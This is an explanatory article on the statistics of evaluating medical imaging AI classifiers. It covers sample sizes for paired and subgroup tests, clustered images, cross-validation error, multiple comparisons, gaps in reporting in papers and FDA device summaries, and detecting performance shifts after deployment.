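*Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, used this formula to plan a comparison of two questionnaires. With $b$ = 0.06 and $c$ = 0.01, the formula gives (0.519 + 0.218)²/0.0025 = 217, or about 220 images. A more elaborate formula by Miettinen, which appears in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, gives about 190.

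The saving depends on how many predictions change in total. The fall in accuracy is 5 points in every row of this table.

| Become wrong | Become right | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 690 |

In the last row, the errors before and after the corruption are unrelated, as they would be with two different sets of patients, so the number of images is about the same as for each of the two separate samples. The upper rows are more realistic because a classifier usually makes many of the same errors on a corrupted copy as on the original.

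Suppose a classifier gets 198 of 220 clean images right but only 187 of their corrupted copies, with 13 predictions becoming wrong and two becoming right. Fifteen coin tosses would split at least this unevenly only 0.7% of the time, so the loss is statistically significant. If researchers ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from different patients, they would get a p-value of 0.11 and could miss the loss.

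The exact version of McNemar's test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, and textbooks recommend it when fewer than about 20 predictions change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version has considerably less power than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the result that occurred. Researchers who plan to use the exact test therefore need somewhat more images than the formula gives.

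Twenty images are often enough to reveal a severe failure. If six predictions change and all of them go from right to wrong, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. A corruption that changes 40% of predictions from right to wrong, and none from wrong to right, would change at least six of 20 predictions 87% of the time. The malaria classifier that labelled nearly every healthy cell as infected at low contrast would have failed a test of this size.

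The test also needs no new patients and no more work from radiologists. A subgroup comparison needs both, because researchers can't image the same patient once as a member of each group. They have to find and label enough patients from the rare group.

Researchers can combine the two designs to test whether a corruption harms one group more than another. Suppose 1% of predictions in group A become wrong and 1% become right, while in group B 6% become wrong and 1% become right. The variance of the change per image is 0.02 in group A and 0.0675 in group B. To detect the 5-point difference between the groups' changes in accuracy, researchers need 7.84 × 0.0875/0.0025, or about 270 images from each group, far fewer than the 680 per group needed to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups of equal size.

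A small test set can reveal these failures only if someone tests for them. An ordinary test set has no corrupted copies of its images and often no record of which group each patient belongs to. A hospital could have 220 suitable images and still not know that its classifier fails on slightly darker ones.

### Several images from one patient

All the formulas so far assume that the images are independent. Medical test sets often contain several images of the same patient, and a classifier that gets one of them wrong is more likely to get the others wrong too.

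Suppose each patient contributes $m$ images, and the correlation between the results for two images of the same patient is $\rho$. The variance of the measured accuracy is then $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as the simple formula gives, so $n$ images are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100 images from 25 patients, $m$ is 4. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100/2.5 = 40. If the classifier gets 90 of the 100 right, the interval is about 77% to 96% instead of 83% to 94%.

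Taking more images of the same people soon stops helping. Even with 100 images of each of the 25 patients, the 2,500 images would provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones. The tissue test set that Miller and colleagues used has 85,054 patches from ten slides. Nobody has reported the correlation between patches from the same slide, but if it were only 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 100 independent patches.

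André and colleagues warn that ignoring this structure generally makes intervals too narrow, but they leave the size of the effect to future work. A common remedy is to bootstrap patients instead of images, so that each resampled test set includes all of a patient's images or none.

### Cross-validation with few samples

Developers with only a few hundred images may not want to set some aside for a single test. In cross-validation, they split the images into training and test sets, train and test a classifier, then repeat with different splits and average the scores. They can then use every image for both training and testing, though never for both in the same split.

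In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured how far cross-validated accuracy can be from true accuracy. He generated artificial data with two classes, trained a linear classifier that was about 75% accurate, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

He also calculated the error bars that researchers would normally report, based on how much the scores vary between splits. The table shows both for two kinds of cross-validation, one that leaves out a single sample at a time and one that makes 50 random splits with 20% of the samples in the test set. About 90% of the actual errors fall within the ranges shown.

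| Samples | Leave one out, reported | Leave one out, actual | 50 splits, reported | 50 splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 points | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±7.4 points | ±10.3 points | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±4.1 points | ±5.9 points | ±1.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points | ±0.6 points | ±2.1 points |

With 50 splits, the actual errors are about four times as large as the reported ones. The usual calculation treats the splits as 50 independent tests, but each sample appears in about ten of the test sets. Varoquaux got similar errors with a classifier that knew the true rule and needed no training, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of samples rather than unstable training.

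Experiments with real brain scans also gave errors of at least 10 points either way. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored each method on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. Each method's two scores typically differed by up to about 15 points.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They found that repeated splitting can reduce the noise in a score as much as a test set several times larger would. For $K$ splits, the test set is in effect larger by a factor of about

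$$G \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the share of the data in each test part, multiplied by the correlation between the errors that two of the trained models make on the same samples. The formula has the same form as the one for several images per patient, because splits that test the same samples also repeat some of the same information.

Suppose each test part holds 20% of the data. If all the trained models make the same mistakes, $\omega$ is 0.2, and 20 splits give a factor of 4.2. More splits cannot raise it above 5, because the whole collection is only five times as large as one test part. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.25, $\omega$ is 0.05 and the factor is 10.3, because averaging also removes mistakes specific to one trained model.

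Eve and colleagues measured factors in this range. After 20 splits, the factor was 4.1 for a simple linear method on artificial data and up to about 11 on real data, which included tissue images. The gains continued past five splits, where many researchers stop.

These results are consistent with Varoquaux's earlier ones. With 100 samples, each test set has 20, and an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 9.7 points. Reducing the variance by a factor of 4.2 through repeated splitting lowers the standard error to 4.7 points. The estimated accuracy would then be within 7.8 points of the true value 90% of the time, close to the 8.1 points that Varoquaux measured with 50 splits. Repeated splitting is much better than a single split, but an accuracy estimate from 100 samples is still imprecise.

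Cross-validation also estimates how well a training method works on average, not how well the particular classifier a hospital installs will work. Varoquaux adds that developers must keep all of a person's scans on the same side of each split. Otherwise, the classifier can recognise the person instead of the disease.

### Many comparisons and repeated tuning

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A study that checks five patient groups under four image changes already runs 20 tests.

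The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Each test then needs more data, because the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.02. The group that formed 10% of the test set needs about 820 members instead of 430.

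André and colleagues ran more than 3,000 tests to compare interval methods. At the 5% level, they could have expected over 150 false alarms even if the methods did not differ. They used a correction that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among significant results. This correction is less strict than one that limits the chance of any false alarm, and it suits a search through many subgroups, where researchers can follow up each finding with new data.

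Worst-group accuracy has a similar problem even without significance tests. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in each of ten groups, and the test set has ten images from each. The chance that a given group scores 70% or lower is 7%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 52%. The lowest score therefore tends to understate the classifier's accuracy, and the group with that score may have scored lowest by chance.

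Choosing the best of many scores on a small test set tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a classifier on the same 100 test images, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 89% on average, or 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy. With 10,000 test images, it would be only about 0.9 points too high. Versions of one classifier share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the best score would still overstate the accuracy on new patients.

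Varoquaux showed that trying many methods on a small dataset can produce a high score by chance. He used scans of a person's brain taken as the person looked at faces or places, and swapped the two labels in every second session, so the expected accuracy of any method was 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who published only the best result from four sessions would have reported a strong effect where there was none.

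The standard protection against overfitting to the test set is to tune on validation images and use the test set only once. The "reusable holdout", a method from 2015, lets developers consult a test set repeatedly by adding noise to some of the results it returns. Varoquaux notes that this prevents such overfitting but does not make estimates from a small sample more precise.

Selection can also happen between studies. Varoquaux combined several reviews of research on diagnosing brain disorders from scans and found that small studies generally reported higher accuracy than large ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers mainly published their best results. However, large studies also tend to include more varied patients and scanners, which could lower accuracy by making diagnosis harder.

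### Images that all come from one scanner

A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of images from one source. It does not account for differences between that source and the places where a hospital will use the classifier.

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on scanner A and 70% accurate on scanner B, and half of all patients go to each. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A developer who tests it on 10,000 images from scanner A gets a 95% confidence interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%, which is correct for scanner A but far too high for all patients. Testing on another million images from scanner A would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to 80%.

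A test set of 100 images, 50 from each scanner, would be more useful. With typical results, the classifier would get 45 right from scanner A and 35 from scanner B. The interval for overall accuracy would be 71% to 87%, which includes the true value. The 20-point difference between scanners would be significant (p = 0.01), and a test of this size would detect it about 73% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to hospitals. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If a test set has $n$ images, divided equally among $h$ randomly chosen hospitals, the standard error of the average accuracy is approximately

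$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{h}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Adding images from the same hospitals reduces sampling error, but not the error caused by differences between hospitals. If accuracy averages 90% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points, 1,000 images from one hospital estimate that average with a standard error of 5.1 points. The same number of images split evenly across ten hospitals gives a standard error of 1.8 points.

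Varied training data can also reduce differences in performance between sites. Varoquaux cites studies in which models trained on brain scans from many sites worked as well at new sites as for new people at familiar sites. But he warns that a model may be using some other difference between the patients, as the pneumonia networks did when they recognised the hospital.

Deliberate corruptions can make up for some of the missing variety. A developer with images from only one scanner can darken them or add noise to imitate another, and the paired test needs few images to detect a loss. This tests only the differences the developer thinks of and can imitate. The standard error across hospitals is harder to correct, because images from a single hospital contain no information about $\tau$, so the developer cannot calculate how much wider the interval should be.

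## How medical studies report, and what later monitoring catches

A formula for the number of test images helps only if researchers collect that many and report how uncertain their scores are. To check how often they do, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 126 classification papers and 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective conference on medical image computing.

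More than 80% of the papers printed the best method's score in bold, usually to support a claim that a new method beats older ones. Only 13% of the classification papers ran a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was 1 percentage point of accuracy. About 65% of the classification papers used a separate test set. The median test set had 500 images, and the middle half ranged from 98 to 4,970.

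The paired test needs only about 220 images to detect a 5-point loss under a corruption, so more than half of these test sets were large enough. But a subgroup that makes up 10% of 500 patients has only 50 members, too few to reliably detect a loss much smaller than 18 points.

Over half of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Among the classification papers that gave one, 12% reported confidence intervals. Standard deviations were more common, but no classification paper computed one on an independent test set. Most came from cross-validation, repeated training or a method the paper did not explain.

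### The chance that the winner is no better

Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated how often the apparent winner might be no better than the runner-up. The answer depends on how often the two methods are right about the same images, which papers rarely report. Let $c$ be the share of images that both methods classify correctly. With $n$ test images and measured accuracies $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$, the numbers of images that only A or only B gets right are

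$$x_A = n(\hat p_A - c), \qquad x_B = n(\hat p_B - c)$$

The Bayesian method starts by treating every combination of true shares as equally likely, then updates this with the two counts. The result is the probability that A is no better than B, given the reported scores. A p-value instead measures how often a lead this large would appear if A were no better. The Bayesian probability here equals the chance of getting at least $x_A+1$ heads in $x_A+x_B+1$ coin tosses.

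Suppose method A is 80% accurate and method B 79%, on 500 images.

| Both methods right | Only A right | Only B right | Chance that A is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (lowest possible) | 105 images | 100 images | 36% |
| 67% | 65 images | 60 images | 33% |
| 75% | 25 images | 20 images | 23% |
| 79% (highest possible) | 5 images | 0 images | 2% |

The same 1-point lead can therefore be fairly convincing evidence or almost none. To choose a value for $c$, Christodoulou and colleagues trained five network designs on 12 other medical tasks. The median share of images that two networks both classified correctly was 67%, and the middle half of the values ran from 47% to 83%.

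Using the median, they found a chance of a false claim above 5% in 86% of the classification papers, and above 30% in 58%. This does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The 86% figure (95% confidence interval 73% to 93%) is about 37 papers, because it covers only the 43 that gave a test set size and accuracies for at least two methods.

They repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% and reached the same conclusion, but this check is weaker for very accurate methods. If two methods are 95% and 94% accurate, they must both be right on at least 89% of the images. All three assumed values are below that, so the procedure replaces them all with 89%. At 89%, the two methods never fail on the same image, which is unlikely because some images are hard for every network. With 500 images, the chance of a false claim is 25% at that value and 11% if both methods are right on 93% of the images. Since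 11% is still above 5%, the main finding may well hold, but the exact percentages depend on an assumption that nobody can check without each paper's predictions.

Christodoulou and colleagues also simulated the test set size needed to bring the chance of a false claim below 5%. For a lead of 1 point, it is at least 4,000 images, eight times the median size. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 79%, it is about 6,800 images if both methods are right on the same 67% of the images, and 2,400 if they are both right on the same 75%. These figures leave out variation from the random seed, which makes a claim about a training method even less certain.

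### One segmentation paper in 221

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had earlier surveyed the same 221 segmentation papers in more detail in *Confidence intervals uncovered*. They found that 55% of the papers did not report any measure of variability and only one gave confidence intervals.

They reconstructed the missing intervals for 77 papers. To do this, they estimated the standard deviation between images from the average overlap score, using a curve fitted to results from an earlier competition. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median lead of 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the winner's interval. A paired comparison could still detect a difference between the two methods, so this does not prove that they are equally good.

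The 2024 survey has no data on classifiers. Its count of one paper in 221 therefore does not apply to them, and neither do its interval widths, because classification needs more images for the same precision. The evidence on classifiers comes from the 126 papers in the 2025 survey.

### What authorised devices disclose

Most methods in conference papers never reach patients. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it publishes a summary. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for 691 AI-enabled devices authorised up to July 2023, about three quarters of them in radiology.

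Only 127 summaries (18%) gave the number of sites in the study, so it is unclear whether the other 564 devices were studied at one hospital or several. Among the 127, the median was four sites and the middle half ranged from two to seven, so at least three quarters, or about 95 devices, had data from two or more sites. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median was 300.

Sixty summaries (9%) reported performance separately for at least one patient group. The share rose from 2.5% for devices authorised before 2021 to 19% for later ones.

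Three other reviews covered different sets of devices or studies. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed by August 2024, of which 505 had a reported clinical study. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) used journal articles instead of FDA summaries and found 545 studies of 252 radiology products.

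| Review | What the review counted | Sex | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Jain and colleagues | Performance by group, 691 devices | 49 | 37 | 17 |
| Windecker and colleagues | Information on groups, 505 devices | 145 | 117 | – |
| Almarie and colleagues | Who took part, 168 devices | 73 | – | 26 |
| Walston and colleagues | Performance by group, 545 studies | 62 | 67 | 9 |

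The higher shares in the second and third rows don't show that testing was better. Almarie and colleagues counted summaries that gave the make-up of the test group, such as the number of women, even if they didn't give the accuracy for women. Windecker and colleagues' description could mean either the make-up of the test group or the accuracy for each subgroup.

Japanese products show a similar gap. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product had results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity, and three (15%) had results broken down by scanner manufacturer. One of these three detects lung nodules, and its sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE scanners to 69% on Canon scanners. False alarms varied more, from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer.

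One reason for the missing data is that the FDA's 510(k) process does not always require a clinical study. In this process, a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared about 97% of the devices in Windecker and colleagues' review this way. The summaries for 218 of the 903 devices stated that no clinical study had been done.

### What the US regulator asks for

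The FDA set out its current thinking in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency marks the draft "Not for implementation" and describes its recommendations as non-binding. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the FDA's top priorities for the following 12 months.

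The draft recommends that manufacturers analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and the equipment that acquired the data, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025). Mondaq's copy of the article adds that validation data should come from sites that did not supply training data, and that manufacturers should write their subgroup analysis plan in advance. Using separate sites would expose a network that has learned to recognise the hospitals in its training data, and planning the analysis in advance makes it harder to search through many groups and report only the favourable ones.

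Sources disagree on how firmly the FDA asks for confidence intervals. André and colleagues write that it requires them in submissions for AI devices. Christodoulou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA insists on them in its recommendations, citing two guidance documents and two federal regulations. The regulations cover software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions and software that analyses medical images. Only the regulations are binding, and only on the manufacturers they cover. The 2025 draft is guidance, so it cannot by itself require confidence intervals for every device.

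### What surveys can establish about products in use

Surveys measure what manufacturers and researchers disclose. Walston and colleagues note that current rules do not require companies to publish the evidence they submit for approval, so the regulator may have seen subgroup results that the public summary leaves out.

A survey also cannot tell us whether a product works less well for some patients, but the published figures do set a limit on how badly it could be doing. Suppose a product has an overall sensitivity of $S$, and a group makes up a share $x$ of the diseased patients. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to that group, which gives

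$$S_{\min} = 1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

Walston and colleagues apply this to a widely studied chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. If women are 47% of the diseased patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero, because the product misses 16% of diseased patients, which is more than the whole group. Such an extreme result is improbable, but the overall figure does not rule it out.

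Even when studies record subgroups, the subgroups may be too small. Walston and colleagues calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex. If a tenth of the people tested have the disease, a study needs about 2,800 people. By this kind of calculation, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare men and women. Walston and colleagues also found no clear evidence that newer studies report subgroup performance more often, whereas Lin, Jain and colleagues found a clear rise in such reporting in FDA summaries. The two reviews used different documents, so both findings could be correct.

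Recalls and injury reports come from actual use, but they are a poor measure of accuracy. Lin, Jain and colleagues found 489 adverse events for 36 of the 691 devices, and 458 of these were malfunctions. Manufacturers recalled 40 devices, mostly over software faults such as lost scans, although one recall was for low sensitivity. Users would not notice a malfunction if a classifier missed 5% more tumours on a new scanner. Prospective trials could measure the classifier's effect on patients, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices.

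### Comparing incoming images with reference images

A hospital can look for problems itself after it installs a classifier. The quickest methods, which do not need diagnoses, test whether each week's images could have come from the same distribution as a reference set, such as the images from the original validation study.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy (2025)*, a review of such methods, describes two main approaches. In the first, developers train a second classifier to tell reference images from incoming ones, then test this "domain classifier" on images it has not seen. If its AUC is near 0.5, it cannot separate the two groups, and there is no sign of a shift. A high AUC means that the incoming images differ from the reference images.

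The second approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it only on reference images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately. A rise in the average error therefore suggests a shift, but a fall could too, since blurred images have less fine detail to rebuild.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, applied tests of this kind to changes in the subgroup mix. Their example is a product validated on images from many kinds of equipment but used mostly in hospitals with poorer equipment. In their experiments on retinal photographs and tissue slides, recent statistical tests could detect such changes. They concluded that tests based on a domain classifier could be particularly useful for monitoring products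 after release.

### How many images a shift test needs

The number of unseen images needed to detect a shift depends on how different the new images are from the old ones. If the domain classifier sees equal numbers of old and new images and there is no shift, it is right half the time. The table shows the number of unseen images needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| True accuracy of the domain classifier | Unseen images needed, half of them new |
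|---|---|
| 75% | 23 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |

Training the domain classifier takes additional images. A new scanner that changes every picture might put a hospital in the first row, where a day's images could be enough. A change in the subgroup mix is much harder to detect. Suppose scanner B's share of the images rises from 10% to 20%, and the domain classifier can recognise the scanner perfectly. It does best by labelling every scanner B image new and every other image old. This is correct for 20% of the new images and 90% of the old ones, an average of 55%, so detecting the change takes about 620 unseen images.

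If the image files record which scanner was used, the hospital can count the images from each one. If a scanner is known to have previously supplied 10% of the images, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 85 images. Counting this way takes far fewer images than a general test, but it works only for attributes that the files record.

A hospital that repeats the test every week will also get false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health (2025)* treats monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests and cites earlier work that tracked medical images with CUSUM charts. These charts add up small deviations over time:

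$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is how far day $t$'s average lies above normal, in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a sustained rise of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to $C_t$ each day and triggers the alarm on day 11. A rule that flags only days more than three standard deviations above normal would have about a 2% chance of catching the same rise on any given day.

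### Shifts without lost accuracy, and losses without a shift

A detected shift shows that the images have changed, but the change may not affect the diagnosis. The metal marker that helped Zech and colleagues' network recognise each hospital could also lead a domain classifier to report an almost certain shift at any new hospital. Whether the disease classifier does worse there depends on whether it relies on the marker too. For example, uniform brightening does not change the output of a linear classifier whose weights add up to zero, even though a shift test would detect the brightening.

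Some shifts improve accuracy. If a classifier is 95% accurate on scanner A and 60% on scanner B, retiring scanner B changes the mix of images and raises overall accuracy.

Other shifts improve one measure while making another worse. One example is a label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. In the invented test set of 200 patients, a fifth had the disease, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose the hospital starts screening healthier people and the share of patients with the disease falls to 5%, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from 80% to 46%.

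The opposite failure is a loss of accuracy that comparing images cannot detect. The monitoring paper calls this concept drift, where the distribution of images stays the same but their relationship to the correct labels changes. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the same X-ray may need a different label.

The classifier's own outputs provide another check that needs no diagnoses. When the new scanner in the earlier example raised every score by 0.8, the share of patients flagged rose from 23% to 48%. About 25 patients are enough to detect a change that large, but the rise could also mean more patients were ill.

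### Waiting for confirmed diagnoses

Only confirmed diagnoses can show whether accuracy has fallen, and they take longer to collect than file records. In the example where scanner B's share doubles from 10% to 20%, accuracy falls from 91.5% to 88%. Detecting that fall takes about 550 confirmed diagnoses, compared with 85 file records to detect the change in scanner share. A hospital that scans 100 patients a week and confirms 20 of the diagnoses would notice the change in scanner share within a week and the loss of accuracy after about 28 weeks.

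Confirmed cases can also be a biased sample. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy or a second scan for patients the classifier flags. If they follow up only those patients, the hospital learns how many flagged patients have the disease but not how many diseased patients the classifier missed. Sensitivity could then fall without anyone noticing. To measure it, the hospital also has to confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of the patients the classifier cleared.

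The two kinds of monitoring work best together. The hospital can use an alarm from a shift test to decide which images its radiologists should check, such as 100 from the new scanner, and routine checks on a random sample can catch changes that leave the images looking the same. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, reports that in its draft the FDA expects manufacturers to have a strategy for finding and correcting changes in performance. The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to measure these changes.

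Correcting a problem may require a new threshold or further training. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise specified updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.
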